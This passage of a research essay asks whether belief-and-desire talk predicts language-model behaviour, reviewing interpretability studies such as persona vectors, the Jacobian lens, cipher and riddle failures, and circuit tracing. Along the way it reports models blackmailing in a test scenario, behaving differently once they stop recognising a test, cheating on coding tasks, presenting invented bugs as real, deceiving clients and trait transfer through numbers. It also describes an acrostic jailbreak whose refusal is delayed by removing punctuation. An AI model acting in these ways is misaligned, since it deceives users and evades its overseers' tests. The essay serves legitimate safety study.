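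Steering with an unrelated vector would be a further check. Sofroniew and colleagues note that their method could also extract vectors for states such as hunger. If steering toward "hungry" raised the blackmail rate as much as steering toward "desperate", the effect would have more to do with characters in need than with desperation.

Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors for early warnings of bad behaviour, but the steering results don't show how well that would work. For the early version of Sonnet 4.5, always predicting no blackmail was right 78 per cent of the time, so a monitor would have to do better than that.

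### Traits, and forecasts from training data

Words for character traits imply less about what happens inside someone than words for emotions do. Calling someone a flatterer mainly describes how she tends to behave, so a model that flatters people in many kinds of conversation has the trait in that sense, whatever happens inside it. A vector for the trait is most useful if it lets us predict the behaviour.

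In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) made vectors for traits including sycophancy, evil and a tendency to invent facts. Given a trait's name and a short description, another model wrote instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and questions likely to bring it out. They then built each vector from the difference between the model's activations on answers that showed the trait and on answers that didn't.

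They used these *persona vectors* to forecast how training on a set of example answers would change a model's character:

predicted shift = average of [a(example answer) − a(model's own answer)] · v

Here a is the average activation over an answer, v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, and both answers respond to the same question. Suppose the example answers score 3.0 on average along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answers score 1.2, the predicted shift is 1.8, and training on the examples should make the model more sycophantic. If its own answers score 3.0, the predicted shift is zero, even though the examples are just as flattering.

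Chen and colleagues found that such forecasts, made before training, correlated strongly with the traits models showed afterwards. They could also suppress a trait by steering the finished model, but this tended to lower its score on a general knowledge test. A vector that predicts a trait well can therefore affect more than that trait when used for steering.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used the same idea to explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They compared a model before and after such training using a sparse autoencoder. One feature that became more active responds strongly to text from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. They could make an ordinary model give harmful answers by turning the feature up, and improve a misaligned model's behaviour by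 turning it down.

This suggests that narrow training makes the model more likely to play a kind of character that appeared in its pretraining data. Researchers find that models trained on bad medical advice also give harmful answers about money or politics. We would expect this if the model had started to play a villain, but not if it had only acquired false medical beliefs. Describing the character as a villain is useful here, but it leaves open whether the model itself has villainous aims.

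### The Jacobian lens

Sofroniew and colleagues decided which emotions to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took their labels from the model's own vocabulary instead. Their *Jacobian lens* turns an activation into a ranked list of the words it disposes the model to say, now or later:

1. Take the activation at one layer and token. Work out how much a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at that token and at later ones. The resulting table of rates of change is a *Jacobian*.
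2. Repeat this across a thousand texts and average the tables. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply a new activation, h, by J to estimate the final activation that it tends to produce.
4. Convert the result into a score for every token, as the model does at its last layer:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the activation, W is the matrix that the model uses to score tokens, and softmax makes the scores add up to 1.

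The averaging in step 2 separates a concept from its use in any one text. Suppose an activation represents a banana. Strengthening it may make "yellow" more likely in a text with a question about colour, and "eat" more likely in a text about monkeys. Over many texts, such effects should largely cancel out, leaving a tendency to say "banana".

Each token has its own direction at each layer, and typically only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The *J-space* is the set of activations that a small number of these directions can add up to. Most of an ordinary activation lies outside the J-space, and the part inside never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

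### What the J-space does

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace* proposed in neuroscience. In this theory, most brain processes work separately, but a few pieces of information enter a shared workspace where many processes can use them. We can talk about this information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

The J-space has versions of these properties. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the lens's list, though the model wrote only the sentence. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the corresponding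 new answer 70 per cent of the time.

A single swap can also affect several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

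The researchers split concept vectors into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, then scaled both to the same size to control for the strength of the intervention. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and used each part to swap its choice for another. The new word appeared among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time with the inside part and 5 per cent with the outside part. The outside part accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in these vectors, so a vector can contain a lot of information about a concept and still have little effect on what the model reports.

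### What the model can do without it

To see what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the removal wouldn't just stop it from speaking. The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive, and finding answers in a passage.

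Removing the directions over the widest range of layers reduced the model's accuracy to near zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step. Its translations, summaries and sonnets also became much worse. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

Two more experiments show the same division within a single prompt. In one, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish. In the other, the model can track a line's length to decide where to break it without any number appearing in the J-space. When someone asks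 how long the line is, numbers appear there, and swapping them changes the answer but not where the model breaks lines.

If these results hold up, mental terms may accurately describe only a small part of the model's processing. "It thinks the passage is in French" correctly predicts the altered model's answers to questions, but not the language it writes in. In an unaltered model, "it knows the passage is in Spanish" predicts both, so an interpretationist has no reason to stop using that description. A representationalist could say that only the information in the J-space plays the role of a belief, since the model can report it and use it for many purposes. An eliminativist could accept that and still expect a mechanistic account of everything else the model does.

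However, the lens may show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they combine, so the J-space isn't a list of beliefs. Chalmers pointed out this gap between finding concepts and finding propositions. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name. A small share of the variation isn't necessarily a small share of what matters, as the comparison of 59 per cent with 5 per cent shows.

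### How close the comparison with the brain is

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark. They discussed the work with Anthropic's researchers while it was under way. They explain that information in the brain enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and that loops between brain regions keep it active. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown such a sudden entry in a model. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network they settled on one country or the other.

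A language model also has no loops of that kind, because information passes through its layers in one direction, although it does read back the text it has written. Dehaene and Naccache add that it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so they doubt that it has a continuous sense of self. People can hold only three or four things in mind at once. Many of the model's 25 directions are words for the same idea, and later tests found room for only about six unrelated words.

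One test adapted from psychology gives more precise evidence about what the J-space is for. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to either name the country or avoid naming it. Removing "France" from the J-space's earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it fail to avoid the name about five times as often. No one could have inferred from the label "France" alone that the model needed this state to avoid naming the country but didn't need it to name the country.

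Dehaene and Naccache think being conscious of something just is having it in such a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, but their results suggest caution about what models say on the subject. Removing J-space directions made Sonnet 4.5 describe its supposed experience in a flat, mechanical way, while control changes of the same size didn't. The removal also flattened the model's descriptions of other people's experiences, so the J-space seems to support a way of writing about experience in general.

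### Whether words in the J-space predict actions

In the blackmail test, the lens showed "leverage" as Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, and "threatening" and "murder" just before its turn to write. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, though anyone who took these words for intentions would have predicted it. In 71 per cent of those runs, the model said that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that figure fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Removing directions for the same number of unrelated words would show how much of this change came from the model no longer recognising the test.

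The model can also show what looks like disagreement internally without acting on it. The researchers found choices on which the model had a clear preference, then made its answer begin with the option it preferred less. "BUT" appeared prominently in the J-space. The model still argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases.

The lens may do better at detecting lasting changes in a model. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. When a user asked it for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", none of which appeared for a normal model. But these words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before further training taught it to cheat, so some of them may reflect associations with coding in those documents. They became more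 frequent as the model learned to cheat, so they probably also reflect something about its disposition.

The strongest evidence that J-space contents matter comes from a prediction the researchers made before testing it. They predicted that if a model reasons with the words it is disposed to say, then changing what it would say if asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to reflect on its principles when interrupted in the middle of tasks. Then they gave it records of work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and asked it for a progress report without inviting any reflection. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, the model's average score was 0.25 before the training and 0.07 after it. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's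 score to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model's score at 0.25.

In a second test, the model played professionals with secret instructions to mislead their clients, and the training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such directions from the trained model raised the score to 0.23. The same removal raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the trained model's increase was probably unrelated to the training.

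## Behaviour predicted from training data and text encoding but missed by belief and desire

When we credit someone with a belief, we expect her to use it wherever it is relevant. If she can count and knows how to spell "strawberry", she can tell us how many r's it has. Language models often don't meet this expectation. Someone who knows what text developers trained a model on, or how software splits text into tokens before the model receives it, can predict many of these failures. They are predicting from the design stance, and usually don't need to examine the model's activations.

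### Ciphers and probable sentences

In a *shift cipher*, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People on puzzle forums hide hints in rot-13, so there are many examples of it online.

If a person decodes a message written in a shift cipher, we assume she knows the method and expect her to decode any other message, with any other shift. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would behave differently, because most of their training consists of predicting the next word of Internet text. They expected models to do better when the correct answer is a probable sentence and when examples of the task are common online. Neither factor should matter to someone who follows the decoding procedure.

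The researchers derived this from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and P(output) is how probable that answer is as text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so P(output) wouldn't matter. But a model learns to judge the fit from examples, and its estimates are imperfect. Take the sentence "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Suppose the model rates the fit of "chanted" at 0.9 and of "changed" at 0.05, but "changed" is a hundred times more probable in that sentence. The odds in favour of the correct word are then

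(0.9 / 0.05) × (1 / 100) = 0.18

so the model writes "changed". GPT-4 made exactly this mistake.

GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried all 25 shifts in a later version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common in a large collection of web text, and less than 3 per cent with any other shift. Given a sentence about a university professor encoded with a shift of 10, it answered "To be or not to be, that is the question". This is also consistent with the theory, because a model that can't judge whether an answer matches the coded message can rely on little except how probable the answer is.

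The 2023 paper presented the predictions and the results together, so readers have to trust that the predictions came first. The later version is better evidence because it added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, which came out after the predictions were public. Across five tasks, every model was significantly more accurate when the answer was more probable, except that Gemini 1.0 couldn't decode any of the ciphers and Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well either way.

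Training models to reason has weakened these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The model's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable answers to 47 per cent for the least probable. The gap between common and rare versions of a task had mostly closed, but it reappeared on harder examples.

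Models without that training continued to struggle with rare shifts. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that GPT-4o handled 82 per cent of ordinary English texts correctly with a shift of 3 but only 34 per cent with a shift of 9. With nonsense words, it scored between 16 and 20 per cent at every shift. By contrast, the reasoning model o3-mini reached 98 per cent across all 25 shifts in tests by Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*. Those tests used only highly probable words, so they show that rare shifts gave this model little trouble, but not that it could decode improbable text equally well.

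### Riddles with the trick removed

An old riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and still leave on Friday. The usual answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 such riddles to remove the trick. In their version of this one, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so the dates make sense without the horse.

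If a model understands both the original riddle and the altered one and wants to answer them correctly, we'd expect it to find the altered one easier, as people did. People got 50.5 per cent of the original riddles right and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones. But someone who knew that the originals had appeared many times in the models' training data would expect the models to give the familiar kind of answer to both versions. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9 per cent on the original riddles and 50.7 per cent on the altered ones.

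Fascendini and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan. They later relaxed the scoring to accept other logically valid answers, but the result held under both rules. They also gave the models the first 40 per cent of each riddle to test whether they could recite the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version.

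So familiar text still influences 2026 models, at least when they answer straight away. None of the models were tested with extended reasoning on, and the results for ciphers suggest that extended reasoning would help. Gemini 3.1 Pro had much less trouble than the others even without it.

### Facts learned in one direction

Anyone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother should also believe that Tom Cruise is her son, since the two are the same fact. If a model can name Cruise's mother, attributing beliefs to it leads us to expect that it can also name Pfeiffer's son. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that models often can't answer such reversed questions, a failure they called the *reversal curse*. According to *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 per cent of questions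 like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to the order in which models learn to predict text. Most language models predict each token from the tokens before it, so the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce her name after his, but doesn't directly train it to produce his name after hers.

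This explains a failure that researchers already knew about, but it also makes a testable prediction that changing the training method should help if it makes the model predict the name that comes first. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared methods that hide parts of a text and train the model to fill them in. It found that reversal requires training the model to predict the missing name. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. This is awkward for representationalists, who would like to find one internal state that represents the fact and is available for both questions.

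The reversal curse persists in 2026, though reasoning reduces it. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to reason before answering. The model could then think of a candidate, recall that candidate's description in the direction it had learned, and check the description against the question. This made it more accurate, but still less accurate than models that had the facts in their prompts. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the model has the facts in its prompt or must recall them from training.

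### Letters inside tokens

GPT-4 receives the word "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters. To count the r's, it has to have learned which letters each token contains. Someone who knows this would expect mistakes, while someone who thinks of the model as knowing the word and being able to count would predict that it can count the r's.

Models did make many mistakes. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports a significant failure rate when GPT-4o counted the r's in 7,790 words. But tokens are only part of the explanation. McCoy and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and it got 99.9 per cent right. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) also points out that a model could count letters exactly without ever receiving them separately. It would only need to store the count for each token and add:

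"str" (1) + "aw" (0) + "berry" (2) = 3

Tests of the token explanation have given mixed results. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and less on how the word was divided into tokens. But *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) obtained meaningful counts from long strings only when the input format broke up the usual multi-letter tokens. Even then, models counted rare letters more accurately than common ones, which tokens alone don't explain. So the token explanation predicts that models will find counting letters surprisingly hard and that separating the letters will help, but it does not predict well which words they will get wrong.

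People mostly used tokens to explain the mistakes after seeing them, so the general failure doesn't count as a successful forecast. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that models couldn't count the r's in "strawberry" "until recently", which suggests that newer ones can. Success on that word isn't very informative, because so many people have discussed it online that a model could have learned the answer. Small open models still have the problem. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, typically "1".

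### Words a model has hardly seen

Developers usually fix a model's token vocabulary before training the model, and may base it on different text from the training text. A string can then be common enough in that text to get its own token but hardly ever occur in the training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", an online username that Rumbelow and Watkins wrote about in 2023.

A cooperative person can usually repeat an unfamiliar word when asked, and belief-desire attribution gives us no reason to expect a model to fail at this. The design-level prediction depends on the token's *embedding*, the vector that represents it at the network's input. Training text that doesn't contain a token provides no information about how to adjust its input embedding. If a token almost never occurs, its embedding may therefore stay close to its random starting values or be shrunk toward zero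 by weight decay, and the rest of the network never learns to process it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this idea to look for *under-trained tokens* automatically. From a model's weights, they predicted which tokens it would have trouble with, then tested the predictions by prompting the model to repeat those tokens. They found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models. The method required access to the weights, but only to a table with one vector per token, and not to anything the model computes while it runs.

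This problem can persist as models become more capable. We should expect it in a 2026 model if the developer built the vocabulary and the training data separately and didn't remove the unused tokens. Outsiders can check for it in models with public weights, but for closed models they would have to try suspicious strings one at a time, so it is hard to say how common the problem still is.

### A preference passed on through numbers

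In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*. They had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982", then trained a "student" model on those numbers. Students sometimes picked up the teacher's trait, although the numbers don't mention cats. Someone reasoning from what the student could learn by reading the numbers wouldn't expect its favourite animal to change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that, when asked about its favourite animal, replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found that the trait transferred when teacher and student started from the same base model, but generally not otherwise.

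We can see why by following one small step of training. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a little training on cats has moved the teacher's weights by a, a list with one number per weight. Let M be the matrix that says how much a small change in each weight changes the model's outputs on number lists. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about M·a. If we train the student to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

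s = η Mᵀ(M·a)

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this takes the student toward the teacher's trait, we multiply s by a, entry by entry, and add the results:

s · a = η |M·a|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step can't point away from the direction that made the teacher like cats. If training on cats changed the teacher's number lists at all, the step points at least partly in that direction.

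For example, if a model has two weights and one output, with M = (2, 1) and a = (1, 1), the teacher's output rises by 2 + 1 = 3. With η = 1, the student's weights move by 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3), so s · a = 6 + 3 = 9. A student from a different base model might also become fonder of cats if its weights moved along (1, 1), but have different effects of weights on number lists, such as M′ = (1, −2). If it is trained to make the same change of 3 in its output, its weights move by 3 × (1, −2) = (3, −6). Then s · a = 3 − 6 = −3, so it becomes slightly less fond of cats. With other values it might become fonder, but this isn't guaranteed. A real student from another base model would also have to imitate every existing difference between the teacher's number lists and its own, and most of these differences have nothing to do with cats.

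Cloud and colleagues published a more general version of this argument with their experiments, so it didn't forecast the original finding. It does make a clear prediction about new pairs of models, which would have been hard to guess from how capable the student is. However, it covers only a small step and gives the direction of the change but not its size. In the cat experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its obsession through a prompt and didn't change its weights. The argument applies there only if the prompt affects the number lists in much the same way as a small change to the weights would.

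Researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, models in the GPT-4.1 class, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but its scope is now in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, the effect should shrink or disappear when developers train the whole network. The dispute is hard to settle for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its training service works.

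### What odder beliefs can absorb

A defender of belief talk can reply that these models have beliefs and abilities, just stranger ones than ours. People are strange too. Someone who can name Tom Cruise's mother may draw a blank on hearing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and we don't say that she never believed they were related. Most of the cases can be described in this way:

| What happens | An attribution that fits | What it doesn't predict |
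|---|---|---|
| The model looks for a trick in an altered riddle | It thinks it has been asked the original riddle | That it does worse on riddles it has memorised better, unless we know which those are |
| It recalls a fact in one direction | It knows the fact but can recall it only from one end | Which end will work for a new fact |
| It miscounts the r's in "strawberry" | It believes there are two | What it will say about "raspberry" |
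| It can't repeat a rare token | It can't make the word out | Which other words it can't make out |
| It starts to like cats | It found a hidden message in the numbers | That an equally capable model from another family will miss the message |

The attributions for riddles and reversed facts need fairly few assumptions, because each covers many questions. The one for "strawberry" covers a single word and conflicts with the model's correct spelling of it. The attribution involving a hidden message is worse, because it would lead us to expect a more capable student to be more likely to find the message, whichever model produced it.

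GPT-4 can be said to expect a coded message to make sense, as a person reading a smudged one would. But that expectation doesn't explain why GPT-4 relied on guessing so much more at a shift of 12 than at 13. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) offers a systematic way to assign odd beliefs about shifts. The researchers gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every answer was equally well supported, but each model favoured some shifts, and the researchers treat these preferences as its "prior beliefs". They stress that this is a summary of the model's behaviour and needn't correspond to anything stored inside it.

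Describing such a belief takes 25 numbers, since there are 26 possible shifts (including zero) and their probabilities must add up to 1. These numbers may predict what the model will guess when the prompt doesn't state the shift, but they don't explain the errors that McCoy and colleagues found, because their prompts did state it.

We can estimate what it costs to assign beliefs one case at a time. Suppose a forecaster has tested a model like GPT-4 only on shifts of 13 and 12, and it got 50 per cent and 2 per cent right. She now has to forecast the other 23. Suppose also that the model will get 50 per cent right at shifts of 1 and 3, and 2 per cent at the remaining 21. The average log scores, where closer to zero is better, are as follows:

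| Basis for the forecast | Chance she gives of a correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "It knows how to decode ciphers" | 50% for every shift | −0.69 |
| "It can do 13 but not 12" | 26% for every shift, the average of the two | −0.37 |
| How common each shift is online | 50% for shifts 1 and 3, 2% for the rest | −0.15 |

The odder attribution in the second row fits everything she has seen, but gives her no reason to treat a shift of 3 differently from a shift of 10. She could improve it by adding that the model is good at the shifts people often write about. Her forecasts would then be as good as those in the third row, but only because she had looked up how often people write about each shift. Dennett required a special story about the origin of any false belief we attribute. Here that story is about training, and she can make the prediction from it without attributing the belief.

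The comparison has a different result for o3-mini, which got 98 per cent right across all the shifts. For probable words, "it knows how to decode ciphers" is an accurate forecast, and counting examples on the web could hardly improve it.

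## Behaviour predicted from internal circuits but missed by belief and desire

A forecaster can expect trouble with rare ciphers or the letters in "strawberry" without looking inside a model. Other failures are harder to foresee from outside. A model may know who somebody is, or know two facts that together answer a question, and still give a response that doesn't fit that knowledge. In several such cases, researchers have traced the internal steps that lead to the response, and in most of them they have also changed those steps to see whether the response changes.

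### Invented answers about half-familiar names

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, it said it couldn't do so with confidence. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write.

After the first answer, we might reasonably think that Haiku wants to avoid false statements and has some idea of what it knows. We would then expect it to admit that it can't name a paper by Karpathy either. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced leads to a different prediction:

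1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features. This happens with any question, so refusing is the default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has features for that particular person, as it does for the basketball player Michael Jordan, they activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the features in the first two steps.
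4. With the refusal suppressed, other features promote an answer, such as "basketball".

Karpathy's name is familiar enough to weaken the refusal at step 3, but a correct answer at step 4 requires a specific fact. Haiku can't recall a title, so it guesses one that would suit a researcher in his field.

The researchers tested this by changing the features. When they turned up the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, a name Haiku doesn't recognise, it stopped refusing and named an apparently random sport. The same change made it invent a paper by Batson. Strongly suppressing those features for Karpathy eventually made it refuse. But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to stop Haiku from answering the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to activate or suppress features much more strongly than the model normally does, and they concluded that they had found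 only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they scored each feature from a sparse autoencoder by

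score = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

and looked for features with high scores, or very negative ones, on all four kinds of name. The best "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Turning it up made the smallest Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing its direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the "known" feature had only a slight effect on the refusal rate. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

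Ferrando and colleagues also found how the "unknown" feature interferes with recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts from the activation at the end of a name, and turning up the feature made those heads attend less to the name.

Both groups made modest predictions. Ferrando and colleagues expected the "unknown" features to activate more often for songs released after the models' training data ended, and found this with 283 such songs. Lindsey and colleagues guessed from the Batson experiment that Karpathy's name would activate the "known" features, and found several weakly active.

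A bolder prediction is that models should make up the most about moderately familiar names. Suppose a model answers whenever a name's familiarity is above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its chance of recalling a real title is the square of the familiarity.

| Familiarity | Refuses | Names a real paper | Invents one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 36% | 64% |
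| 0.9 | 0% | 81% | 19% |

A model that checked whether it could recall a title, rather than whether the name was familiar, would still refuse most of the time at 0.4. Ferrando and colleagues' main data don't show which check a model uses, because the researchers discarded the half-familiar names, those about which the model got exactly one fact right.

In a Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature whose activity just before an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. So the model has some information about whether it is about to make a mistake, and it sometimes answers anyway.

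### Adding without carrying

Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Asked how it got this, it says that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found two paths working in parallel instead:

- On one path, features for rough sizes combine to give "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then "a sum near 92".
- On the other, features for last digits activate a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates "the sum ends in 5".

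Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The researchers saw no sign of a carried 1, and found the same features when they traced the longer prompt that included the question about method. They think Haiku learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. For example, it helps the model write the year 1995 in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume number plus 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model wrote 1998 instead, as they expected.

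That swap doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A better test would swap "ends in 1 plus ends in 1" into the original sum. If the model carries, it should answer 82, because the last digits now add up to 2 with nothing to carry. If it uses parallel paths, it should combine "near 92" with "ends in 2" and answer 92.

The two methods should also produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and only on sums that need a carry. A model whose rough estimate is too inaccurate could be ten too high or ten too low on any sum, with the last digit still correct. A forecaster could check this by giving the model ordinary sums, without access to its activations.

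### Hints and full stops

Lindsey and colleagues did test a prediction about another way a model can misreport its working. They asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku reported a cosine of 0.8. In the circuit, features for the 4 in the hint and for the coming multiplication by 5 combined to give 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from the hint. Suppressing these features made it less likely to write 0.8.

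In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the circuit showed that Haiku calculated the root itself. Changing the hint should therefore change the answer to the first problem but not the second, and it did. We could have guessed that a hint might influence Haiku from its tendency to be too easily persuaded, but the circuits predicted which of the two similar-looking written solutions would follow the hint.

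The researchers made another successful forecast about refusals. They gave Haiku a phrase whose initials spell the name of a weapon, and told it to put the letters together and explain how to make the weapon. Haiku wrote the word, began to explain, and refused only in the next sentence. Since it had just written the word, we would assume it knew what the request was about and expect it to refuse immediately.

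But separate features had each promoted a letter or two, and no feature had represented the whole word beforehand. The features for a dangerous request became active only after Haiku had restated the request. Features that respond to the start of a new sentence then helped cause the refusal. If so, telling Haiku not to use punctuation should delay the refusal, and Lindsey and colleagues found that this made the trick somewhat more effective.

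### Two-step questions and late answers

Suppose a model can complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon", and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono". If it believes both facts, it should be able to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) compared questions of this kind that models answered correctly with ones where they got each step right but the combination wrong. It used six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights.

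To find out what an activation represents, they copied it into a prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"), in place of a dummy name at the end, and let the model continue. If the model went on to write about John Lennon, the activation carried his identity. This revealed a sequence:

1. In the early layers, the activation at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
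2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry information about him to the last token, "is".
3. In later layers, the activation at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono.

In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Lennon first appeared at around layer 8 on average and Ono at around layer 17.

Each layer has its own weights, and an activation passes through it only once per token. If the model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse mainly in layers 5 to 15 but identifies Lennon only at layer 18, the activation has already passed the layers it needs. A person who remembers a name late can still use it to recall the next fact.

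Biran and colleagues reasoned that a second pass through the earlier layers should then help. They copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue from there. This *back-patching* produced the right answer in 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

The figure may include some lucky repairs, because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. The first answer appeared later in failures than in successes for only four of the six models. In 33 to 65 per cent of the failures, the correct final answer could be read at the last token even though the model wrote something else. Lateness probably explains only some of the failures.

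The mechanism implies that an ordinary user should get better results by having the model write down the first answer, since the model then starts the second step with a fresh run through every layer. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching. People already knew that models do better when they work step by step. A new prediction would be that, among questions with equally familiar facts, a model fails more often on those where it reaches the first answer late.

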